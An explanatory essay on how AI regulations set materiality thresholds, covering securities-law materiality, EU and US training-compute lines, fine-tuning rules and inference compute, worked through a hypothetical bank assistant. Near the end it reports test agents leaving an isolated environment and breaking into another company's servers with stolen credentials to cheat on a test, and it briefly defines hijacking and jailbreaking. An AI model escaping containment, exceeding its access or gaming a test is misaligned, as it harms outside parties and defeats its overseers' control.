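# Materiality thresholds for AI components: deciding which models and parts bring a system under oversight

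## What is a materiality threshold for an AI component, and what does it decide?

A materiality threshold is the line above which a thing counts as significant enough to bring a legal duty into force. In the regulation of artificial intelligence the thing is often a component: a model, the further training a firm gives it, a data set, or the software around it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks they pose, protect them against attack and report serious incidents. Nobody proposes to put those duties on every firm that uses a language model to sort its email. Legislators therefore need a rule for deciding which models and which parts matter, and the word for that kind of significance, "material", comes from securities law. (Bank supervisors also use it, in a sense of their own, for the models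 that banks run.)

### The parts of an AI system

Most current systems start from a base model. A developer makes one by running a program over very large amounts of text, code or images and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program predicts that material well. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model. Some developers keep them private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them, which makes the model "open-weight". Training compute is the total arithmetic used to adjust the weights. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. The total measures how much work was done, not how fast.

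A firm that wants a product usually develops the base model further. It may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and may buy or license a data set to do so. It then writes a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. The harness lets the model's output open a file, run a program or send a message, which a bare model can't do on its own. Each time the finished model answers or acts, it uses inference compute, which is separate from the compute used in training.

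Listing these parts is not difficult. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposal for how companies should track their AI, recommends an "AI bill of materials" for every model in use, covering its architecture, training data sources, fine-tuning history and software dependencies. Deciding which entries count is harder, because a late addition that takes little compute can change the whole system. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues report in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) that many techniques applied after the main training run improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase, while using far less compute.

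Suppose a software firm builds an assistant for a bank. It downloads an open-weight general-purpose model that another company trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, then fine-tunes it with a further 8 × 10^24 FLOP, one fifth of the original amount. It licenses a data set from a supplier and writes a harness that connects the model to the bank's files and code. The assistant summarises loan applications for the bank's staff and repairs faults in the bank's code. This kind of arrangement is ordinary, and it leaves four companies each holding part of what a regulator would want to know. The assistant's two jobs also carry different risks. A slanted summary may lead the bank to refuse an applicant a loan, while the skills used to repair code are close to those used to break into it.

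### Where a duty can attach

A legislator could attach a duty to a component, the model, the system or the developer. A duty on a component could require the data supplier to document where its records came from. A duty on the model could require the company that trained it to test it. A duty on the system would apply to the assistant as the bank uses it, and a duty on the developer might require the company to publish a safety policy covering everything it makes.

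One statute can use several of these places. Pistillo and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be secure throughout their lifecycle, and separately requires cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable ones. The second requirement extends to the model's physical infrastructure, so a firm could meet one requirement and fail the other.

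Who bears a duty is also separate from what triggers it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which sets out a scheme for comparing national rules, records the two in different columns. The duty may fall on a provider, a deployer or a supplier. The trigger for a duty to assess risk may be the system's capabilities, what someone uses it for, or a harmful result. In the bank's case, a law could base the trigger on the model's training and still place the duty on the software firm, which did little of that training.

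### "Material" in securities law

The modern definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969 National Industries bought 34 percent of the voting shares of TSC Industries, and five of its nominees joined TSC's ten-member board. The board, with those five abstaining, agreed to sell all of TSC's assets to National, and the two companies sent shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a shareholder, sued over what the statement left out, including the fact that National's president chaired TSC's board.

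The appeals court had treated as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low. It reasoned that if companies faced liability for trivial omissions, managers would protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. Northway had only to show that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available, not that it would have changed anyone's vote.

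Under that standard, Northway could not win without a trial. The statement had already disclosed National's 34 percent and its five directors, and the Court could not say that one more sign of influence was obviously important. The importance of a fact depended on what else had been disclosed, just as the importance of an AI component depends on the rest of the system. A harness with access to live systems may matter a great deal around a strong model and hardly at all around a weak one.

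A standard of this kind is hard to apply to thousands of ledger entries, so accountants adopted a rule of thumb that an error below 5 percent is immaterial unless the circumstances are egregious. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), issued by staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), accepts such a percentage only as an "initial step". In its example, a company's errors together overstate net income by 4 percent, and its managers conclude that nothing needs correcting because no single item is off by more than 5 percent. The staff rejected that conclusion. An error below the threshold can still be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast, earns managers a bonus or conceals an unlawful transaction. Accountants must also weigh errors together as well as individually. Before the bulletin, the SEC had seen a growing number of companies use "immaterial"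 adjustments to manage their reported earnings, and the staff observed that investors would care if a company deliberately kept its misstatements just below the threshold. The bulletin is staff opinion, not a Commission rule.

Judgement can loosen a numerical threshold as well as tighten it. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, studied correspondence between the SEC and companies about accounting errors. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers called the error immaterial although it exceeded 5 percent of earnings, often by a wide margin. The sample covers only companies the SEC had already written to, so it does not represent all errors, but these managers clearly did not treat 5 percent as a binding limit. The balance between fixed rules and judgement is still changing. In January 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming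 Regulation S-K*, cited the "avalanche" passage as a reason to stop requiring companies to disclose immaterial information. By July, according to Mayer Brown's *Chair Atkins Addresses Materiality And Shareholder Proposal Reform*, he was speaking favourably of a general qualifier that would let companies omit required information when it is not material.

AI regulation can take two lessons from this history. The first is that importance is a judgement that depends on purpose and context. The second is that a number makes this judgement workable across many cases, as long as someone may look beyond the number. The reasonable investor test does not carry over, because securities law specifies whose judgement counts and which decision it serves, a vote or a purchase, and AI components have no equivalent person. A component can matter because it adds a dangerous skill, because it shapes a decision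 about someone's life, or because the product contains a regulated model, and whoever writes the rule has to choose which of these reasons count.

### Starting an inquiry and settling one

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule". The rule compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a fixed value, and those who exceed the value face more regulatory scrutiny. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets, for instance, get closer attention from the Federal Reserve. The report acknowledges that most risks rise continuously, while a threshold divides cases into two groups. It also acknowledges that a threshold has to use something measurable, so it often relies on a proxy, an easy measurement that stands in for a hard one.

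Under this definition, a threshold can start an inquiry, as an airport metal detector does when its beep leads to a search. It can also settle one, as a legal limit on blood alcohol does, since a driver above the limit has committed an offence however well he was driving. AI thresholds can work either way, and it is not always clear which kind a legislature has enacted.

The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This presumption is rebuttable, so it holds until the regulated party disproves it. Pistillo and colleagues take it to cover both the capabilities and the systemic risk that goes with them. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that it covers only the capabilities, and that systemic risk must still be shown. That risk would have to be significant for health,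 safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, specific to the high-impact capabilities, and prone to spread at scale along the value chain. The base model in the bank's assistant exceeds the threshold on both readings. On the first, its developer must rebut the presumption to avoid the heavier duties, while on the second, it can argue that systemic risk has not yet been shown.

The two functions also need different thresholds. A threshold that opens an inquiry can be fairly low, because a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary evaluation, while the serious mistake is failing to examine a dangerous model. A threshold that decides whether obligations apply needs to be higher or have better evidence behind it, since every false alarm places lasting obligations on a harmless product. Bommasani and colleagues think that training compute, if regulators use it at all, may work best as an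 initial filter that is easy to apply, and Pistillo and colleagues call it "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Neither group treats a model below the threshold as safe.

### Two ways to draw the line badly

The two errors are usually called over-inclusion and under-inclusion. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a legal definition over-inclusive if it includes cases that do not need regulation, given the regulation's objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that should be included. Both depend on the objective, so a definition that is too broad for one purpose may be too narrow for another. Schuett traces the ban on over-inclusion to the principle of proportionality and the ban on under-inclusion to the requirement that regulation be effective.

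A single rule can make both errors. Bommasani and colleagues consider a threshold based on how many employees a developer has. It could miss small companies that build influential models (their example is the Chinese firm DeepSeek) and catch very large companies in other industries that are only trying AI out. In the invented case, it might well exempt the software firm and catch the bank, which built nothing.

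Besides accuracy, Schuett wants definitions to be precise, understandable, flexible enough to survive technical change, and practicable, so that people can apply them with little effort and the information they normally have. These requirements can conflict. A statute that covered "all dangerous models" would have exactly the right scope, but nobody could apply it. Bommasani and colleagues add that quantities become known at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, has test results only once the model exists, and learns how many people use it only after release. A duty about the choice of training data therefore cannot depend on a quantity known only after release. They also want outsiders to be able to check the quantity. They note that under an earlier New York rule on AI, regulated firms decided for themselves whether they were in scope, and few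 found that they were.

They advise starting from the threshold's purpose. If the aim is to spare start-ups, head count or revenue may be enough. Test results suit a law against misuse, and the number of users is the natural measure for large-scale disruption. Six tests, in use or proposed, reflect different purposes.

| Test | When a component or system counts | The relevant fact in the bank's assistant |
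|---|---|---|
| Scale | A model counts when its training took more than a set number of operations. | 4 × 10^25 FLOP for the base model |
| Modification | A changed model counts as a new one when the change is large enough. | 8 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning |
| Presence in a larger system | A whole system counts when it contains a regulated part. | The base model inside the product |
| Contribution | A component counts when it adds enough to what the system can do. | The fall in successful code repairs without the harness |
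| Role | A model counts when its output carries enough weight in a decision. | What loan officers do with the summaries |
| Tested capability | A model or system counts when it passes a set level on a test of a dangerous skill. | How well the assistant can exploit the faults it finds |

Lawmakers have relied on the first. Bommasani and colleagues found that, as of January 2025, AI-specific thresholds were based primarily on training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the regimes with such thresholds and found none that attaches an obligation to inference. The bank's assistant would therefore meet these numerical thresholds only through the training of its model, whatever its harness lets it do at work.

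## Does the amount of training computation show which models matter?

The bank's base model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is four times the European Union's threshold for the most capable models and less than half the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, so its developer has heavy duties in the EU but, because of this model alone, none under the three state laws. Both sets of lawmakers used training compute to identify models that could do serious harm, but their thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Training compute may not track danger closely enough for either threshold to identify those models.

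### How a developer estimates the total

A developer has to estimate its training compute, and the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out two approaches. One starts from the hardware and multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It stays well below 100 percent because chips spend part of a run waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose the bank's base model was trained on 20,000 chips for 5 million seconds, about 58 days. Each chip could perform at most 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak of Nvidia's H100 for 16-bit numbers, and utilisation averaged 40 percent. The total is 20,000 × 5,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

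The other approach starts from the architecture, meaning the model's design, and counts the arithmetic that the design requires. Developers cut training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the program runs forward through the model to make a prediction, at a cost of about one multiplication and one addition per weight. It then works backward to find how each weight should change, which costs about twice as much. For a standard language model that makes roughly six operations per weight per token:

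training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 16.7 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.67 × 10^13) operations, which is again about 4 × 10^25.

The hardware estimate needs the chip inventory and the log of the run, while the architecture estimate needs the model's design and the size of its data set. An auditor with access to both sets of records can check one estimate against the other. Using the wrong entry from the manufacturer's specification can double a hardware estimate, because a chip's peak speed roughly doubles when it works with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. An architecture estimate will be too high if it counts all the weights of a model that uses only a fraction of them for any one token.

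None of this matters much for the bank's base model. At 30 percent utilisation the estimate falls to 3 × 10^25, and the developer would have to claim 10 percent to get down to the European line. A developer whose estimate comes out at 1.1 × 10^25 is in a harder position, because lowering the assumed utilisation from 40 to 36 percent takes its model under the line. (How to count later fine-tuning is a separate question, which belongs with the rules on modified models.)

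### The European lines: 10^23 and 10^25

The AI Act describes a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission concluded that it could not feasibly list the qualifying abilities, and that the many firms affected needed a simple test. Its guidelines therefore treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (speech or text, including computer code), images from text, or video from text.

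The figure goes back to the Act's preamble, which describes as general those models that have at least a billion parameters (in practice, weights) and were trained on a large amount of data. By the architecture formula, a model with a billion weights reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission settled on 10^23 after a public consultation. Several of its earlier reference examples had used less computation, but academic groups and research non-profits had trained those models purely for research, and the Commission decided that they did not represent the models the Act should cover.

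The criterion is only indicative, and the guidelines give examples of models that meet it but are not general-purpose. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech generates text and exceeds the threshold tenfold, but it does one narrow job. The Commission also excludes models that only read text aloud, sharpen images, fill in damaged pictures or compose songs. A weather model or chess program of that size does not meet the criterion, because it generates none of the listed outputs. However, a model below 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do a wide range of tasks well.

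The 10^23 threshold is therefore provisional, and the Act's wording decides whether a model is covered. A provider whose model is above the threshold must keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some of these duties do not apply to open-weight models released under a free and open-source licence.

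The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in the "systemic risk" class. A model in that class loses the open-source exemption, and its provider takes on the heavier testing, reporting and security duties described earlier. The provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once the model has passed the threshold or the provider knows that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones or presents no systemic risk for some other reason.

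If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, the extra duties end when the provider is told of the decision. If it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The model stays classified as having systemic risk while the Commission considers the case. In practice, this follows the broader reading in the disagreement described earlier, that the presumption covers systemic risk and not only high capability. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

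The base model in the example writes text and code and can do many kinds of tasks, so it meets both thresholds. Its developer published the weights, but that doesn't exempt a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

### The American line: 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, introduced the 10^26 threshold to American policy. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than that many operations, and on their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A model trained only on gene sequences can be small compared with language models and still help someone design a pathogen, so the order's drafters accepted that the amount of compute that matters depends on the data. President Trump revoked the order in January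 2025, and the definition in California's law has no equivalent threshold for biological models.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at its own frontier AI law, in September 2024. According to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, his main objection was that the bill targeted all large models regardless of risk, when it should have targeted risky models of every size. The state then enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which kept a size threshold but attached lighter duties to it. The California State Assembly called it "much narrower than its predecessor" in its analysis of the bill.

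California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The count includes both integer and floating-point operations, so developers can't avoid the threshold by switching from one to the other. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), every frontier developer must publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and set up whistleblower channels. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state summaries of its risk assessments. Violations can cost such a developer up to $1 million each.

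New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same figure. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the Illinois law was the first in the country to require outside safety auditors.

| Line | Where it applies | What follows above the line | Bank's base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP, plus language, image or video output | EU | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Over |
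| 10^25 FLOP | EU | Presumed systemic risk: notification, evaluation, incident reports, security | Over |
| 10^26 operations | California, SB 53 | Transparency and incident reports; a risk framework if revenue also exceeds $500 million | Under |
| 10^26 operations | New York, RAISE Act | Safety and incident-reporting duties for developers | Under |
| 10^26 operations | Illinois, SB 315 | Safety duties that include outside audits | Under |
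| 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data) | US federal government, 2023 to January 2025 | Reports on models and safety tests | Under |

The cluster in the worked example performs 8 × 10^18 operations a second in practice, so it would cross 10^23 after three and a half hours, 10^25 after two weeks and 10^26 after nearly five months. Adding the software firm's fine-tuning brings the bank's model to 4.8 × 10^25, less than half the American figure. The model's original developer could still be a frontier developer in California because of another, larger model. That developer would then have duties there, although the bank's model would not count as a frontier model.

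### Why legislators chose compute

Compute is known earlier than test results or user numbers, as Bommasani and colleagues pointed out. A developer that plans to run 20,000 chips for two months can estimate the total in advance within a reasonable margin. European and Californian law both make use of this. The Commission expects notice as soon as a provider knows that its model will cross 10^25 operations, and the Californian law covers a developer once it starts the training run. Some precautions, especially protection against theft, are worth little if they come later, because thieves can copy the weights on the day training finishes.

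Compute is also hard to hide. Two months of work by 20,000 chips leaves purchase orders, electricity bills and usually a contract with a data-centre operator, so an outsider can check the developer's total. A model can do badly on a test because the testers did not try hard enough or because the model held back, but neither changes the amount of compute used to train it. Current American laws could make more use of this advantage. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and RAISE place duties on model developers alone, whereas SB 1047 would have extended them to compute providers, the companies best placed to confirm a developer's figure.

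A compute threshold also spares small firms, because computation costs money. If an hour on one chip costs $2, then at 40 percent utilisation a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10^26 about $140 million, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. A university laboratory or a start-up that fine-tunes other companies' models will not cross either threshold by accident, and it can establish this without a lawyer. The Commission gave much the same reason for using compute at 10^23 FLOP, where far more companies have to work out whether they are covered. It calls compute an "imperfect proxy", but one that combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number that providers can estimate without much difficulty.

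These advantages matter only if compute is related to ability. The evidence that it is comes from scaling laws. When developers increase a model's size, data and compute together, its errors in predicting text fall along a smooth, predictable curve, and better prediction has generally brought better performance on other tasks. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that the laws have more than a decade of evidence behind them. He runs the AI company Anthropic, which has an interest in the claim, but companies would probably not have kept paying for larger training runs if those runs had stopped producing better models.

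The link between compute and general ability also helps regulators because a rule based on compute can cover models with dangers nobody has yet thought to test for, whereas a test for biological weapons knowledge detects only that knowledge. This may be the best argument for a compute rule, since AI keeps developing in unexpected ways.

### Why the same total means less each year

Scaling laws describe what happens when a developer adds compute without changing its methods. But better data and training techniques reduce the compute needed for a given ability each year, while the legal threshold stays fixed. If the compute needed halved every year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over three years. When SB 53 became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that more capable and riskier models might be trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

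In December 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic stated that most of the company's 2026 models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If he is right, most of that year's models from one of the companies lawmakers had in mind when they wrote frontier AI laws fell below the 10^26 threshold. Anthropic had little to gain from suggesting that its products fall outside those laws. He gave no totals, so outsiders can't tell how far below the threshold these models were or which ones exceeded it. A single model above 10^26 FLOP is enough to keep Anthropic a frontier developer in California, with duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. But the duties that attach to each frontier model would not cover the models below the threshold, however capable they were.

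Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable and came out about six months later. According to Epoch, OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute, by putting more effort into the later stage of training and applying it to a smaller base model. In that stage, a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers are right. OpenAI does not publish its compute totals, so this is an outside estimate. If the estimate is correct, a regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have placed the less capable one higher.

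The Carnegie Endowment notes that DeepSeek's models, as of late 2025, would have fallen below California's compute threshold, although the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models. Hijacking a model means planting instructions in material it reads so that it acts for someone else. Jailbreaking means using prompts to get around its safety training. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems, because it concerns safeguards rather than ability, and a model's abilities limit the harm it can do once its safeguards fail. Still, it shows that two models with similar abilities can pose quite different risks, and no threshold based on training compute could detect that difference.

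California's legislators foresaw some of this. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation. From 2027 the California Department of Technology must also report each year on whether the state should update its definitions. (The Commission must likewise adjust the European line when technology requires it, and what it should do is a matter of dispute.)

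A fixed computation threshold will be awkward to update because it becomes less accurate in two ways. As training methods improve, dangerous abilities become possible in models below the threshold. As chips get cheaper and companies spend more, ordinary models cross it. The number of models above the threshold can therefore grow while the share of dangerous models it catches shrinks. Raising the threshold would fix the second problem but make the first worse.

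### Compute spent after training

A model's performance can keep improving after training ends, even though its training compute total stops growing. Many current models write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, and they do better on hard problems when allowed more steps. A harness can also make a model try the same task many times and keep the attempt that worked. Both methods use inference compute, which no existing compute threshold counts.

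Suppose the bank's assistant, if misused, can break into a piece of software in 5 percent of its attempts. If it makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. The harness also needs a way to recognise success. An attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but there is no similar check for whether a summary of a loan application is fair, so a bank with 50 summaries would still have to choose between them.

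The 50 attempts take very little computation compared with training. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, or 8 × 10^11 for a model with 400 billion weights. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, 50 attempts take 4 × 10^18 FLOP, about one ten-millionth of the training computation. Adding inference to the training total would therefore barely change it, although in this case the inference raised the chance of success from 1 in 20 to more than 9 in 10. The ability comes from how the computation is arranged, which a larger total would not show. Counting all the inference a company sells would give a large number, but it would mostly measure how many customers the company has.

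The gains that Pistillo and colleagues report for techniques applied after the main training run illustrate the same difficulty. If the software firm's fine-tuning and harness together were worth a fivefold increase in training compute, the assistant would perform like one built on a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the American threshold. The compute counted under the law would still be 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or at most 4.8 × 10^25 with the fine-tuning included.

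### Should the American line move to 10^25?

The obvious response to McCandlish's statement is to lower the cutoff, and 10^25 has been proposed in the American debate over federal legislation. If most of a leading company's new models fall below 10^26, a law meant to cover leading models needs a cutoff that those models exceed. A cutoff of 10^25 would also match the European figure, so a developer selling in both markets could make one calculation, and it would bring the bank's base model under American rules.

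The requirements that crossing the computation threshold would trigger have since changed. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on how developers build and test their models, and that governments should set rules for both. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the proposals would require companies to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build a more advanced successor. SB 53, by comparison, mostly requires companies to publish and report information.

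David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected on the day the essay appeared. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that the threshold would cover developers of less capable systems, that its costs would burden small firms more than rich ones, and that it would give established laboratories an advantage. He put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

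He is right that an audit takes a bigger share of a small company's budget, since it costs about as much as a large company's. But the article doesn't estimate the expense, and the firms in question are small only next to Anthropic or OpenAI. A company that trains at 10^25 FLOP has spent about $14 million on chip time for the final run alone. How much the objection matters depends on what companies are required to do. Notifying a regulator and publishing a test report would be a modest addition to a budget of that size. A resident evaluator and a three-month wait could make a small company give up training its own models.

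The figure of 10^27 is harder to accept because it doesn't fit with McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26. Both could be true if the very largest runs reach 10^27 while most products come from smaller ones. But then the largest run is a poor guide to how much computation a capable model needs, and the hundredfold gap shrinks to less than tenfold for many of the models that people use. Neither man published the totals needed to check this. A lower threshold would both help and hurt Anthropic, since it would burden smaller competitors, as Sacks suggests, but also bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules.

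A threshold of 10^25 operations is easy to defend if crossing it only starts an inquiry, through notification and a first round of testing, but much harder to defend if it leads straight to embedded evaluators and waiting periods.

### Incidents that a compute line does not reach

A model can be well above the training-computation threshold and still cause harm that its developer has no duty to report. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The agents got onto the internet and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to KTVU, OpenAI said the agents had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test.

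SB 53 has a threshold for incidents that is separate from its compute threshold. According to the National Law Review, incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its own developer to get round safety controls. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes catastrophic risk as 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. A break-in by AI agents at another company could easily fall below the incident threshold if it injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in losses, unless the agents also deceived their developer. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not change this.

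Governor Newsom therefore asked state agencies, in a September 2026 order, how to widen the list to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". They published their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, its recommendations include reporting more kinds of incident, cutting the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, and making developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Much of that computing would be inference, so the disclosure rule would be a rare one that covers compute used after training, although only for one purpose.

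The report may also loosen the connection between compute and the duty to be safe. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" and independent testing through training, development and deployment. Read literally, this would cover the software firm that built the bank's assistant as well as the company that trained its model. But CalMatters describes the requirement to show that a model can be shut down in an emergency as applying to developers of "large AI systems", which suggests that size would still decide some duties. The reach of the new rules is unsettled, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, includes the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's approach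 for years. The state's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and a bill that covered all AI companies would need some other way to distinguish the software firm's duties from those of a laboratory training at 10^27 operations.

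## When does modifying a model create a new regulated model?

The software firm in the example used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune the bank's base model, which another company had trained. If the result counts as the firm's own model, the firm takes on the duties of a model's maker. Otherwise, those duties stay with the company that trained the base model, which published the weights and may not know the firm exists. The AI Act's preamble says that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act gives no conditions for when this happens.

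### The European one-third rule

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies another company's model, called a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, calls this the "core materiality test" of the guidelines. The idea comes from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, under which an important overhaul of a product's performance, purpose or type may make it a new product.

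A firm can't easily tell whether a change is "significant", so the Commission added a numerical indicator. It expects a change to be significant when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The original model here took 4 × 10^25 operations to train, so the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25. The software firm used 8 × 10^24, or 20 percent of the original compute, so by this indicator it is not a provider.

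The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. The architecture formula from the previous section makes the effect clearer. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of weights unchanged, so the weights cancel out:

modification compute ÷ original compute ≈ tokens used in the modification ÷ tokens used in the original training

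The test is therefore roughly whether the modifier trained on more than a third as much text as the original developer. For the bank's base model, trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 5.6 trillion. The software firm's fine-tuning corresponds to about 3.3 trillion tokens and cost about $11 million at the chip prices assumed earlier. Few firms adapt models on that scale. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines describe the criterion as primarily forward-looking.

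A threshold set as a fraction of the original training compute also allows larger changes to larger models. A firm could use 10^26 FLOP to modify a model trained with 10^27 FLOP and stay at 10 percent, even though that is more than twice the compute used to train the bank's base model.

The rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. When the provider develops its own model further, the Commission treats every later version as the same model, however much compute the provider adds, and expects the provider to keep its documentation and risk assessments up to date. It may be unclear who made a modification. If the software firm had fine-tuned a closed model through the provider's online service, the weights would have stayed on the provider's computers, and the Commission says control of the weights may be important in deciding who made the modification.

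### When the modifier does not know the original figure

The firm can calculate 20 percent of the original developer's compute only if it knows or can estimate that amount. If it can't, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For a base model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

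The bank's base model has systemic risk, so if the software firm doesn't know the model's total training compute, its 8 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning is more than twice the limit and makes it a provider. If it knows the total, the same fine-tuning doesn't make it a provider. The gap between the two limits can be much larger for models just below the systemic-risk class. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier that knows the total has a limit of a third of that, or 3 × 10^24, which is about 90 times the limit for one that doesn't.

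The modifier may have trouble finding out how much compute was used to train the original model. According to the Commission's FAQ, the technical file that providers keep for the authorities includes this figure. The FAQ's description of the separate file for firms that build on the model covers intended tasks, technical specifications and training data, but not compute. A modifier can get the model's size from published weights, but not the number of training tokens, which the architecture formula also needs. A provider that wants others to build on its model could solve the problem by publishing its training compute.

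### What a modifier then owes

Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model must document their changes, adopt a copyright policy for the data they added and publish a summary of that data. These duties don't extend to the original training. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

The Commission's FAQ presents this limit as a general one, but the guidelines apply it only to the documentation and copyright duties. If the base model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier then owes the full systemic-risk duties. A risk assessment confined to the fine-tuning would make little sense, because the danger usually comes from how the fine-tuning changes abilities the model already had.

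If the software firm doesn't know the original figure, it therefore faces the Act's heaviest duties for models. If it contests the systemic-risk classification, it can't rely on safeguards it has added, because the Commission treats those as ways of managing the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and €15 million is more than the fine-tuning cost.

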